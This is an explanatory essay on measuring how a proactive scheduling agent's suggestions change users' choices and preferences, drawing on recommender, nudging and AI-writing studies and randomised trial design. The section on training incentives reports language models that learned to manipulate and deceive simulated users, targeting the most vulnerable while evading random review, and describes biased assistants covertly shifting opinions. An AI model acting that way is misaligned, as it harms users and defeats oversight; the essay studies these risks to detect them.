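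*Understanding Echo Chambers in E-commerce Recommender Systems* (2020) grouped shoppers in a similar way and found the opposite of the MovieLens result. Each group had 1,910 people. For shoppers who followed recommendations, the variety of items recommended fell from 1.0945 to 1.0882 on the paper's scale, a drop that was statistically very clear but only about 0.6 per cent. For those who ignored recommendations, it fell from 1.0992 to 1.0989, a change too small to distinguish from chance. These figures describe what the system offered rather than what people bought, so they don't directly contradict the finding about what MovieLens users watched.

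Monitoring a scheduling agent should include tracking comparable office workers who do not have one. If their meeting times narrow just as much as the users' do between January and June, the agent is probably not the cause.

### What Spotify found in 2020

Anderson and colleagues compared each person's algorithm-driven listening with their self-chosen listening. Their main dataset covered over 100 million paying Spotify users, who played songs around 70 billion times in the first 28 days of July 2019. They counted a play as user-driven if it came from a search, the person's own collection or a playlist made by another user, and as algorithm-driven if it came from a source such as a personalised playlist or an automatically generated radio station.

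Anderson and colleagues found that algorithm-driven listening was less varied than user-driven listening for the vast majority of users. People whose listening became more varied over a year also tended to shift from algorithmic sources towards their own playlists. Anderson and colleagues do not claim that the algorithms caused the difference, since people may use recommendations when they want more of the same and search when they want to explore. A team would face the same problem if it compared an agent's suggestions with the meetings a user booked by hand. Withholding suggestions at random avoids this problem because the user does not choose which decisions she makes alone.

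In the same study, people's variety scores in July 2018 had a correlation of 0.72 with their scores a month later and 0.56 with their scores a year later. Tastes were fairly stable across the group, but many individuals' scores rose or fell. A calendar from a year ago is therefore only a rough baseline for what one person would choose now.

Spotify users with more varied taste were more likely to stay with the service. Among the least active users, the rate of leaving was 30 percentage points above the average for those with narrow taste and 5 points above it for those with varied taste. Among the most active users of the free version, those with the most varied taste were 35 percentage points more likely to become subscribers than those with the narrowest. Devoted music lovers may both explore more and pay more, so these figures do not prove that variety keeps customers.

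In a one-week experiment on 540,000 users of the free version, however, ranking songs by how well they matched a person's taste, instead of by popularity, increased plays by 26 per cent for people with narrow taste and by 10 per cent for people with varied taste. An assistant judged on users' immediate responses will similarly tend to look best with users who want a narrow range of help, whether or not the assistant caused that narrowness.

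### How the statistics can mislead

Small samples make choices look less varied than they are. If a user has no preference among the four bands, the true entropy of her choices is 2 bits, but eight choices will rarely split evenly across the bands. The average entropy is about 1.7 bits for eight choices, equivalent to 3.2 options, and 1.97 bits for 80. If the team compares 80 offers with the eight choices she made when suggestions were withheld, her choices will look too narrow, and a narrow offer may seem to suit her.

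Park's audit deals with this by count matching. For each user, it repeatedly draws a random sample of recommended articles, equal in size to the number of articles she clicked, and measures each sample's variety. This adjustment shrank the difference in variety between recommendations and clicks, but among 251 users with enough data, clicks were still more concentrated than recommendations, by 0.082 on the HHI. The news app was therefore offering a wider range of categories than its readers opened, which is the opposite of the pattern that should worry a team.

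Even eight unaided choices can reveal a large mismatch. If the user's true choices matched the June offers, the chance that four or fewer of the eight fell in the first band would be only 2 per cent. If she chose that band 30 per cent of the time, the chance would be 94 per cent. Detecting a smaller difference for one user would take many months of withheld suggestions.

Measuring the entropy of offered times across different kinds of meeting can hide narrowing or suggest it where there is none. Suppose a user has equal numbers of team meetings and client calls, and in January the agent offers 9:00 and 15:00 equally often for both. By June it offers only 9:00 for team meetings and only 15:00 for client calls. The offers are still split equally overall, so their entropy is still 1 bit, but she no longer has a choice of time for either kind of meeting. Now suppose instead that the agent has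 always offered 9:00 for team meetings and 15:00 for client calls because those times suit her. If her client work ends, the overall entropy falls from 1 bit to 0, although the agent treats each kind of meeting as before.

To avoid both errors, the team should calculate entropy separately for each kind of meeting and then average the results, using the same weights in both months:

entropy within kinds = Σ (share of meetings of that kind) × (entropy for that kind).

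The user's available hours also matter. If her afternoons are already full, an agent is correct to offer only mornings.

### One user and the whole population

Suppose 100 users each receive offers spread evenly across the four bands. Six months later, the agent offers each user only one band, with 25 users per band. Each user's entropy has fallen from 2 bits to 0, but the entropy of all the offers combined is still 2 bits, so a dashboard that pools users would show no change in entropy. To detect narrowing, the team has to calculate each user's entropy and then average the results.

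*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment on Spotify that gave everyone podcast recommendations but personalised them only for the treatment group. Personalisation increased listening and made each person's podcasts less varied, while listening across the whole group became more varied.

In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation of Amazon purchases, one recommender made the population's purchases much more concentrated, while individual shoppers' purchases became slightly more evenly spread. The population's Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly across products and approaches 1 when a few products dominate, was 0.95 when users always followed the recommender and 0.71 when they ignored it. With the same recommender in the music data, individual listening also became more even, but mainly because people redistributed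 their plays among artists they already knew. A rise in a user's entropy therefore doesn't show that she has discovered anything new.

Even the similarity between users depends on how much they consume. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) found that people who adopted Spotify listened to a larger set of music, which alone made overlap with other people's listening more likely. After adjusting for this, the researchers found that adopting Spotify made people's listening less alike.

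*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment, which covered 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the other received each improvement as Netflix released it. With the improved version, the HHI, a measure of concentration, fell across titles by 5.7 per cent for recommendations and 1.2 per cent for plays, as viewing moved from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles. Subscribers also watched 1.2 per cent more distinct titles on average.

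This is encouraging evidence that better predictions need not concentrate everyone on the same few items. It is weaker evidence about individual narrowing, because the HHI pools all viewers and some of the extra titles may reflect people watching slightly more overall. All the researchers worked at Netflix, and 60 days is a short time for habits to form.

The improved recommender also slightly lowered the share of started titles that viewers went on to watch for at least 30 minutes, which a team might have taken as a measure of success. Viewers watched more titles for that long, but the total number they started grew faster. The researchers suggest that the better recommendations led people to try extra titles that they liked less on average. A scheduling agent's acceptance rate could fall for the same reason when the agent begins to offer a wider range of help.

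## Do suggestions change what users choose and want?

An agent's suggestions may change only what a user chooses today, or they may change what she prefers. The agent may also leave her out of practice at choosing for herself. Each of these effects needs its own evidence.

| Effect | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A changed choice now | She accepts 10:00 but would have picked 15:00 | Choices with and without the suggestion, where chance decides who sees it |
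| A lasting change in preference | She books mornings when the agent is silent | Unaided choices before the suggestions begin and weeks after they stop, compared with those of a random group that never saw them |
| A loss of practice | She overlooks clashes when she plans a week alone | A planning task without the agent, for people whom chance assigned to months with it or without it |

The effects can occur separately. A user might accept convenient morning meetings all year and return to afternoons the day she switches the agent off. She might also still want afternoon meetings but have become slower at finding a time that suits six people.

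### Options that take effect by themselves

Much of the evidence on changed choices concerns defaults, which are options that apply unless a person picks something else. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared an opt-out choice, where the option was preselected, with an opt-in choice, where people had to ask for it. Preselection raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (d = 0.68). Where people chose yes or no, it raised uptake by 27 percentage points on average. Results varied widely, however. Forty-six datasets showed a clear positive effect, ten no clear effect and two a negative one.

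Defaults influenced choices more when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. They also had more influence on consumer purchases than on environmental decisions, which is a reason to monitor shopping assistants. A scheduling agent's proposal resembles a recommendation too, since the agent has read the user's calendar. It usually isn't strictly a default, because nothing happens if the user ignores it, but it becomes one if the agent sends the invitation unless the user objects.

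The 27-point figure probably overstates the effect of a suggestion, because it compares a default in favour of something with a default against it. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an earlier experiment on organ donation that also tested having no default. When people had to choose without a default, 79 per cent chose to donate. That rose to 82 per cent when donating was the default and fell to 42 per cent when not donating was. The default that matched what most people would have chosen anyway therefore changed the result by only 3 points, compared with 37 for the other. Similarly, proposing mornings may hardly affect a user who likes mornings and strongly affect one who doesn't.

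In four experiments and a combined analysis that added four pilot studies, *The Limits of Defaults* found that defaults in favour of an action had a larger advantage when people had little time to decide. With more time, the advantage was trivial or absent. People often deal with calendar suggestions in a second or two between other tasks, which is closer to having little time.

Researchers also disagree about how far to trust the published averages. If journals mostly print successful experiments, the published average will be too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed a large collection of studies on nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented. Correcting for this bias cut the average effect from 0.43 to 0.04. For the group of techniques that includes defaults, the average fell from 0.58 to 0.12,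 with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43, and it was unclear whether the true average was above zero. Jachimowicz and colleagues had checked their own collection for the same bias and found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing.

Some nudges may still work even if the average effect is near zero. Maier and colleagues found signs of real differences between studies. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) adds that the correction assumes a symmetrical spread of true effects. Since 91 per cent of the published estimates are positive, a symmetrical spread around zero would require many unpublished negative results. A spread in which most effects are small and a few are large would also fit the data. The blog's own method puts the average of the positive effects at 0.37, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60. A team that wants to know how strongly its agent influences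 people should therefore measure that influence directly rather than rely on an average from this literature.

### Suggestions that change what people write

Writing assistants resemble proactive assistants more closely, because they offer suggestions while the person is working. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, asked 109 people to write captions for 12 photographs each on a touchscreen. The keyboard always showed three suggested words for four of the captions and showed none for another four. For the remaining four, it showed suggestions only when its language model's confidence passed a threshold, which was set to hide about half of them.

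The researchers counted a word as predictable if the keyboard would have suggested it before the writer typed its first letter. This measure works even for captions written without suggestions. Captions contained an average of 6.7 unpredictable words without suggestions and 5.6 with them. When the keyboard showed only its confident suggestions, the average was 5.8. Most of the effect remained even with half of the suggestions hidden, so a team can't assume that an agent that makes half as many suggestions has half the influence.

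Captions also became slightly shorter. Arnold and colleagues think people sometimes skipped a word because the keyboard had offered the one after it. For example, a writer about to type "green tennis court" sees the suggestion "tennis" and leaves out "green". A scheduling agent might have a similar effect if it offers a time before the user has considered whether the meeting is necessary.

People still liked the suggestions, which reduced effort and typing errors. When asked which keyboard had helped most with accuracy, detail and speed, they chose the one with always-on suggestions 206 times and the one without suggestions 20 times. But a satisfaction survey would not have shown that the captions had lost some of their less predictable words.

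Suggestions can also affect opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, a language model that the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

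Participants with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the assistant's side in a given sentence, and the average opinion in their posts shifted by about half a standard deviation. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group. Survey answers shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, less than half as much as the writing did. By this measure at least, much of what people wrote with the assistant did not become their stated opinion.

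Haste explains some of the effect on the posts. The people who wrote fastest moved furthest towards the assistant's view, but those who took four to six minutes to write five sentences still moved by about a third of a standard deviation. Most participants also did some of the writing themselves. They wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggested text and took only 11.5 per cent entirely from the assistant.

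Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10 per cent of those whose view the suggestions supported called them unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those whose view they opposed. Most participants also did not think the assistant had affected their argument. The study's main weakness is that Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for participants' opinions beforehand. They asked them at the end to recall their earlier view, and the assistant had slightly affected what they recalled.

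### Do people notice, and do warnings help?

A later study in Science Advances by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), corrected that weakness. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone, some received suggestions of about 24 words in favour of testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, those who received suggestions were almost half a point closer to the AI's position afterwards than those who wrote alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone do not account for the shift.

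In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with a biased assistant moved from their earlier position towards the AI's, and the control group did not. Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote, or explaining it to others afterwards, did not reduce the shift (Scientific American, *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*). About three-quarters of the people with AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*).

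In the first experiment, roughly 30 per cent of people who received suggestions accepted none of them, and their opinions shifted too. These people selected themselves, so their comparison with the control group is not fully randomised. But Jakesch and colleagues had found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same was true here, those who accepted nothing probably started out further from the AI's view, which would tend to hide a shift rather than create one.

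The result matters for monitoring because logs record an ignored suggestion as having had no effect. The office worker may ignore a proposal for Tuesday at 10:00 and then, with that time in mind, book Wednesday at 10:00 herself. A team will miss this effect if it compares accepted suggestions with ignored ones, so it has to compare decisions where the suggestion appeared with decisions where it did not.

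### After the suggestions stop

The writing experiments measured opinions soon after the writing. Dolan notes that they don't yet show whether the shift lasts for weeks or grows with repeated use. They show that participants' choices changed and that their attitudes were still different a few minutes after the task, which falls well short of showing that they formed new preferences.

Other experiments have measured what people do without the AI's help. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* used a simulated medical task in which people classified images of tissue with advice from a fictitious AI system that made systematic errors. In one experiment, they then did the same task unaided and repeated the system's errors. A similar test for a scheduling agent would pause its suggestions and record which times the user picks.

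In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. They made the first 150 judgments without an AI. On each of the next 300 trials, a participant gave an answer, saw a biased AI's answer and could then change her own. People changed their answer on 33 per cent of the trials where the AI disagreed and on 0.3 per cent where it agreed. The researchers also report that working with the AI increased people's own bias. An agent could similarly ask the user, from time to time, which time slot she would pick before showing its proposal. She might then stick to her answer to be consistent, so this method could understate the agent's usual influence.

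Loss of practice is harder to establish. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people who write with AI stop retrieving ideas from memory and instead evaluate and develop the ideas the software presents. The office worker does something similar when she checks whether Tuesday at 10:00 will do without thinking through her week. This finding describes how people work while they have the tool. To test for a loss of skill, researchers would have to give them the same planning task without it and compare the quality of the result and the time taken. Slower planning might not matter to someone who never intends to plan alone again, unless the service failed or she could no longer tell when the agent's plan was bad.

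### From essays to calendars

None of these experiments used a calendar, and several differences suggest that a scheduling agent would have less influence. The researchers deliberately made the writing assistants one-sided, and in Jakesch and colleagues' test, judges found that 86 per cent of the model's complete sentences supported the intended view. A scheduling agent's preference for mornings may be much milder. Its suggestions are also short, and *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), which studied single-word suggestions, cites earlier findings that longer ones may influence opinions more. A suggestion such as "Tuesday at 10:00" contains no argument, and the user learns from experience what a meeting at that time is like.

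Other differences suggest that an assistant's effect could be stronger than in the experiments. Participants each wrote one essay, whereas a user who sees 80 suggestions a month sees 960 in a year and has little reason to examine each one. She probably also holds her preference for one time over another less firmly than a view on the death penalty, and *When Stereotypes GTG* cites evidence that weaker attitudes are easier to change. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people without a settled opinion may infer one from their own behaviour. By that reasoning, someone who has attended thirty morning meetings may conclude that she prefers to meet in the morning.

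The writing experiments are good reason to expect an agent's suggestions to change some choices when it makes them. They also make a lasting change plausible, but they provide no estimate of its size for a calendar. To measure it, a company could give the agent to a random half of the people on its waiting list, pause the suggestions after six months and compare the meeting times that the two groups then choose. About 390 people in each group would need to stay in the study for the full six months to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, which is a small number of people for a large company.

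### Why training may favour changing the user

The influence described so far could be accidental, but training can also favour policies that change the user. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) gives the example of a content recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its score by learning more about its users, as its makers intend, or by changing who its users are or what they like so that their clicks become easier to predict. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is the paper's term for a change in the data caused by an algorithm's own behaviour.

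Such an incentive is *hidden* if the system behaves as though the incentive did not exist. Changing the learning method or the training process can reveal it, and the system then begins to exploit it. One such change is to the period over which developers count rewards, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a user accepts 70 per cent of afternoon slots and 60 per cent of morning ones. After a month of nothing but mornings, she would get used to them and accept 85 per cent. At 80 suggestions a month, afternoons bring 56 acceptances every month. Mornings bring 48 in the first month and 68 in each month after that. A policy trained to get the next suggestion accepted will offer afternoons. A policy trained to get the most acceptances over six months will offer mornings, because

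48 + (5 × 68) = 388, and 6 × 56 = 336.

Training can produce the second policy without any concept of habit or influence built in, as long as users in the data who received morning suggestions early on accepted more later. A team could also get this result without training on long-term rewards, by training several versions on immediate responses and keeping the one with the most acceptances after six months. Long-run measures such as retention help a team notice slow harm, but using them as training targets carries this risk.

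In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users in several practical settings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good feedback. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with the rest.

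Targeting of this kind would be hard to find by ordinary sampling. Suppose, hypothetically, that 2 per cent of users are vulnerable and an agent manipulates them in half of their conversations. Then 1 conversation in 100 is manipulative. Reviewers who read 100 conversations at random have a 37 per cent chance of finding none, and the manipulation will hardly change the product's average rating. Williams and Carroll also warn that two remedies, further safety training and using another model to filter out bad answers during training, may look more promising than they are.

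Both papers show what a learning system can do when it is rewarded for changing or exploiting users. The users in Williams and Carroll's experiment were programs, so it cannot establish how often real people would give in, or how often a commercial system would find the tactics that work on them. The writing experiments measured real changes in people, but researchers had written the bias into the assistants by hand, and no model had learned to influence anyone. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o came closer to combining real people with a model that learns from them, since its training included users' ratings, but OpenAI did not measure whether those users' preferences changed. A full test would train a model on real people's responses while independently tracking what they want, with safeguards for the participants.

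### Which influence is objectionable?

If an agent changes what its user wants, developers can no longer judge it simply by whether she gets what she wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) states the problem mathematically. The usual model of step-by-step decisions, the Markov decision process, has a single reward function, which assigns a value to every step. The paper replaces this with a family of functions,

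R_θ(s, a, s′),

where s is the situation, a the AI's action, s′ the situation that follows and θ the person's preferences at the time. The AI's actions can change θ, and the same step may be worth a different amount under each θ. Somebody therefore has to decide whose valuation counts, that of the person before the change or after it.

An invented example shows how the answers conflict. In January, the office worker likes to concentrate in the mornings, so she values a month of afternoon meetings at 10 and a month of morning meetings at 6. If the agent schedules her meetings in the morning for two months, her preferences change, and from then on she values a month of morning meetings at 12 and a month of afternoon meetings at 6. The table gives the total value of six months under each plan.

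| Preferences that count | Agent keeps to afternoons | Agent moves her to mornings |
|---|---|---|
| Those she had in January | 60 | 36 |
| Those she has each month | 60 | 60 |
| Those she has in June | 60 | 72 |

The agent should leave her afternoons alone if it goes by her January preferences, but move her to mornings if it goes by the preferences she ends up with. Scoring each month by her preferences at the time gives a tie over six months, but over a year mornings score 132 and afternoons 120. This comparison also depends on a 12 in June meaning more satisfaction than a 10 in January. If she is just rating more generously in June, the advantage of mornings may disappear, and there is no obvious way to check.

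All three standards have unwelcome results. Relying on her January preferences would stop the agent from introducing her to something better, such as written updates in place of a weekly meeting. Relying on her June preferences rewards an agent for giving her wants that are easy to satisfy. Counting her preferences as they change also rewards this whenever the agent has enough time. The paper compares eight standards and finds that each one either may allow undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

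All advice influences people. A colleague who recommends written updates is also trying to change how the office worker runs her week, and few would object. Saying nothing also has an effect, because it leaves her with her present habits, and even a neutral list of free times has to put one of them first. A rule against all influence would therefore forbid the help that people want from an assistant. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* argues that nudges may be much less effective than researchers once thought. But even weak influence can matter, because a small average effect can include a large effect on a few people, and an agent makes its suggestions hundreds of times.

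The reply answers a blanket objection to influence, but it leaves open which changes are acceptable. One possible criterion is whether the influence is disclosed. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* lists disclosing the designer's intent among the features that affect whether a default is legitimate, and considers whether such features make defaults less effective. In Williams-Ceci's second experiment, telling people about the bias did not protect them from it. An agent that favours mornings should still tell its user, so that she can change its settings, but telling her does not make the influence harmless.

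A more demanding criterion is whether she would approve of the change if she understood how it came about. This separates many cases sensibly. Shown her calendar before and after, she may be glad that written updates replaced a weekly meeting, but less pleased to learn that she lost her mornings because she accepted morning meetings most readily. But she judges the change with the preferences she has now. If the agent has made her fond of morning meetings, she may endorse them for that reason. In Sharma and colleagues' study, the people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave the chatbot good ratings.

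Ease of reversal avoids some of this circularity because it doesn't depend on her present opinion. The team can examine what she would have to do to get her old pattern back. Resetting the agent may take one tap, but by June her colleagues may have planned their weeks around her morning meetings, and a reset won't change their schedules. The criterion also misses changes that she could easily reverse but never notices. Those changes will probably stay, just as most people in the YouTube Shorts study never returned to refine their preferences unless the software asked.

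Each criterion covers part of what the other misses. A reversible change gives her a real chance to act on her reflections, and prompting her to reflect makes her more likely to notice the change. The developers can reduce the circularity further by asking early. In January, the agent could ask which parts of her week she would like to protect and which she is happy for it to experiment with. If she asks it to protect her mornings and they are full of meetings by June, the agent should show her that earlier answer before asking whether she likes the new arrangement. She is entitled to change her mind, so her January answer can't settle the matter. But seeing it lets her compare her earlier and current preferences without relying on a memory that the agent's suggestions may also have altered.

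## What would the user have done without the suggestion?

A team can find this out by withholding a random share of the agent's suggestions and recording what users choose on their own. At each decision point, the scheduling agent chooses a suggestion, such as Tuesday at 10:00, and the software logs it. The software then randomly shows or withholds the suggestion. If the user doesn't see it, she arranges the meeting herself, and the software logs the slot she picks.

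The agent must fix its suggestion before the draw. The shown and withheld cases then contain the same mix of easy and hard meetings, quiet and busy weeks, and good and bad suggestions, apart from chance differences. The effect of showing a suggestion is

effect = P(slot chosen, suggestion shown) − P(slot chosen, suggestion withheld),

where the slot is always the one the agent had settled on. The table gives invented figures for two agents.

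| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Users choose the slot when they see the suggestion | 80% | 80% |
| Users choose the same slot when the agent withholds it | 75% | 30% |
| Effect of the suggestion | 5 points | 50 points |

Agents A and B both have an acceptance rate of 80 per cent. Agent A mostly suggests what users would have done anyway, while Agent B changes the outcome of half the decisions on which it makes a suggestion.

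### Why leave it to chance?

Asking users would be simpler, but people are poor judges of their own need for help. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) studied proactive help with email drafts and found that the preferences people reported differed from those their behaviour revealed. Users may be no better at saying which slot they would have picked without the suggestion.

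Another method is to have people choose before they see the suggestion, as in the experiment on judging faces. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes another such experiment, in which researchers did not count a recommendation as followed if it matched the participant's first answer. This separates influence from agreement, but a user who has to pick a slot before every suggestion no longer saves any effort.

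Comparisons over time are also easy to run but hard to interpret. *In-Browser Agents for Search Assistance* (2026) compared a week without suggestions with the next two weeks, when participants had an assistant. Their search queries grew from 3.5 to 4.1 terms, and their sessions shrank from 6.8 to 5.2 queries. The assistant may have caused both changes, but participants may also have been searching for different things in those weeks.

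The same study's acceptance rate of 36.4 per cent does not show that users kept their agency, though the study treats it as a sign that they did. If users would have typed the suggested query on their own only 5 per cent of the time (an invented figure), the suggestions would have changed almost a third of their choices. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) says that assessing agency takes more than measuring whether a user accepted advice.

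That paper also describes a four-week chatbot study by Fang and colleagues, which had the same self-selection problem as the MovieLens study. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the conditions the researchers assigned had no significant effect. Comparing people who keep a scheduling agent with people who switch it off has the same flaw.

### A large effect may be good or bad

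Agent B's 50 points show that it has a lot of influence, but not whether users are better off. It may be finding slots that users would have missed for six-person meetings, or filling mornings they meant to keep free. To find out, the team has to compare what happened after the shown suggestions with what happened after the withheld ones. If users later move 8 per cent of the meetings in the shown group and 16 per cent in the withheld group, the suggestions probably helped. If the figures are reversed, the suggestions probably did harm. The team can also compare how often other attendees decline, how long the meeting took to arrange, and whether users say they would book it again.

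The team needs to compare all the suggestions the agent showed, whether or not users accepted them, with all the suggestions it withheld. If the team counts only the accepted ones, it removes the cases where the suggestion suited the user badly, and the agent looks better than it is.

An agent with a small effect can still be useful. Agent A's users would mostly have reached the same slot without it, but they benefit if each accepted suggestion saves them two minutes of searching and typing.

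*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* also recommends that a study specify which changes would count as adverse, and why, as well as the possible benefits. Doing so in advance limits false alarms. A team that tests 12 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5 per cent level has a 46 per cent chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference even if the agent has no effect.

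### How many suggestions does the team need?

For two groups of equal size, the standard formula for the number of decisions in each group is

n = 7.85 × [s(1 − s) + w(1 − w)] / (s − w)²,

where s is the share of users who choose the slot when they see the suggestion and w is the share who choose it when they don't. The constant 7.85 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. For Agent A, with s = 0.80 and w = 0.75, the answer is about 1,090 decisions in each group. Agent B's effect is ten times as large, and about a dozen in each group would do, although the formula is only rough for such small numbers.

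Few teams would want to withhold half of all suggestions. The next table shows what Agent A's 5-point effect requires at lower rates.

| Share withheld | Suggestions withheld | Suggestions shown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,090 | 1,090 | 2,180 |
| 20% | 714 | 2,860 | 3,570 |
| 10% | 644 | 5,800 | 6,440 |
| 5% | 615 | 11,700 | 12,300 |

Withholding 10 per cent of suggestions instead of 50 per cent reduces the number withheld by about 450 but triples the total number of suggestions needed. Withholding 5 per cent reduces the number withheld by only another 29 and nearly doubles the total. At 80 suggestions a month, a single user would take almost seven years to supply the 6,440 needed at 10 per cent, so a team can detect small effects only by pooling data across users.

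These figures treat every decision as independent. Eighty decisions by one person usually tell the team less than eighty by different people, and how much less depends on what the random draw assigns. If it assigns whole users, so that some see every suggestion and others see none, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of decisions per user and ρ is the correlation between two decisions by the same user. With 80 decisions each and an invented ρ of 0.05, the factor is 4.95. The team then needs about 5,400 decisions in each group, or 68 users per group instead of 14.

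If the software randomly chooses at each decision whether to show the suggestion, the team can compare each user with herself. A person who always books mornings does so with or without the suggestion, so her habit cancels out. But suggestions may influence some users more than others. If every user had the same 5-point effect, 81 users with 80 decisions each would be enough when the team withholds 10 per cent of suggestions. If the effect varies between users with a standard deviation of 10 points, the team needs about 112 users, or roughly 9,000 decisions. With that much variation, the team needs at least about 32 users however long it follows them, because it can learn little about everyone else from a long record of a few people.

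### HeartSteps and the micro-randomised trial

Health researchers call this design a micro-randomised trial. *Micro-Randomized Trials* (Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues, 2015) proposed it for apps that prompt people at particular moments, such as when a smoker is tempted to smoke. The design assigns each person again at every decision point, so it can show when a prompt works and whether it keeps working, whereas an ordinary trial assigns each person once and tests the app as a whole. *Sample Size Calculations for Micro-randomized Trials in mHealth* (Liao, Klasnja and colleagues, 2015) worked out how many participants such a trial needs when each person may be randomised hundreds or thousands of times. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) covers trials with several kinds of prompt and a yes-or-no outcome, which is closer to the case of a scheduling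 agent.

The best-known example is HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages inactive adults to walk and counts their steps with a wristband. Each participant chose five decision points a day. At each one, the app suggested a walk with probability 0.3, suggested breaking up a period of sitting with probability 0.3, and stayed silent with probability 0.4. Over 42 days this produced 210 random draws per person. Klasnja and colleagues calculated that, because of these repeated comparisons, 43 participants would be enough to detect a small effect even if people were available for a suggestion only half the time.

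The app made no random draw when a suggestion would have been dangerous or pointless. According to *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021), it sent nothing to people who were already walking or whose phone sensors indicated that they might be driving. Participants could also turn suggestions off for up to eight hours. The analysis compares only moments when a suggestion was possible. A scheduling agent's team should likewise record when a suggestion was possible, because users who tire of the agent may mute it more and more, and the measured effect then describes only those who have not muted it.

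*Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019) reports the trial's results. Across 44 adults, a suggestion added 35 steps to an average of 253 over the next half hour, an increase of 14 per cent that was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Suggestions to walk added 24 per cent, while suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect. At the start of the study, a suggestion of either kind raised the step count by 66 per cent, but this effect diminished over time, so a team that tested HeartSteps for only a few days would have greatly overestimated its effect.

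Early responses can reflect confusion. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft experiment that changed the mail button on the msn.com home page. People clicked the button until they learned that it had changed. Microsoft ended the test early to avoid annoying them.

HeartSteps also shows how much the measurement period matters. The researchers considered 5 or 15 minutes too short for someone to act on a suggestion, and feared that an hour would include too much unrelated walking. Even a real increase over 30 minutes might not make anyone more active overall, since a person who walks after a suggestion may walk less later in the day. For a scheduling agent, the period has to be long enough for the user to arrange the meeting without help. She might accept Tuesday at 10:00 within a minute, but take four days to book the same slot by herself. If the team stops counting after one day,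 it will wrongly conclude that the agent changed her choice.

With a scheduling agent, the effect can also decline because users have adopted the agent's habits. Suppose that in January users choose the agent's slot 80 per cent of the time when they see it and 30 per cent when they don't, and that by June the second figure has risen to 75 per cent. The effect has fallen from 50 points to 5, although the acceptance rate is still 80 per cent. Withholding single suggestions can't show whether users adopted the agent's habits or the agent learned what they like, because everyone in the experiment has had the agent for six months.

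### Recording suggestions that nobody sees

Advertisers have long faced the same problem: they want to know what people who saw an advertisement would have bought without it. One solution was to show the control group a charity's advertisement in the same place. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) explains why this fails on modern platforms. The platform learns who clicks on what, so it shows an advertisement for expensive shoes to people who like shoes and one for a sea turtle charity to people who like turtles. These two groups would have bought different numbers of shoes even if neither had seen an advertisement.

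Their alternative shows the control group whatever would normally have appeared in place of the shoe advertisement. The platform runs a simulated auction to find out when the advertisement would have won, and logs a "ghost ad" at that moment. The team can then compare people who saw the advertisement with people who would have seen it. In a test with an online sports retailer, Johnson and colleagues found that the advertisements raised sales by about 11 per cent.

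For a scheduling agent, a log of withheld suggestions serves the same purpose. After withholding a suggestion, the agent should stay silent instead of offering its second choice, since otherwise the experiment would measure the difference between two suggestions. Without the log, the team could not check whether the user chose the withheld slot anyway. It would also have to measure outcomes such as later cancellations across all decision points, including those where the agent had nothing to suggest. If the agent had a suggestion at 40 per cent of decision points, a 5-point effect would shrink to 2 points, and the experiment would take about two and a half times as long.

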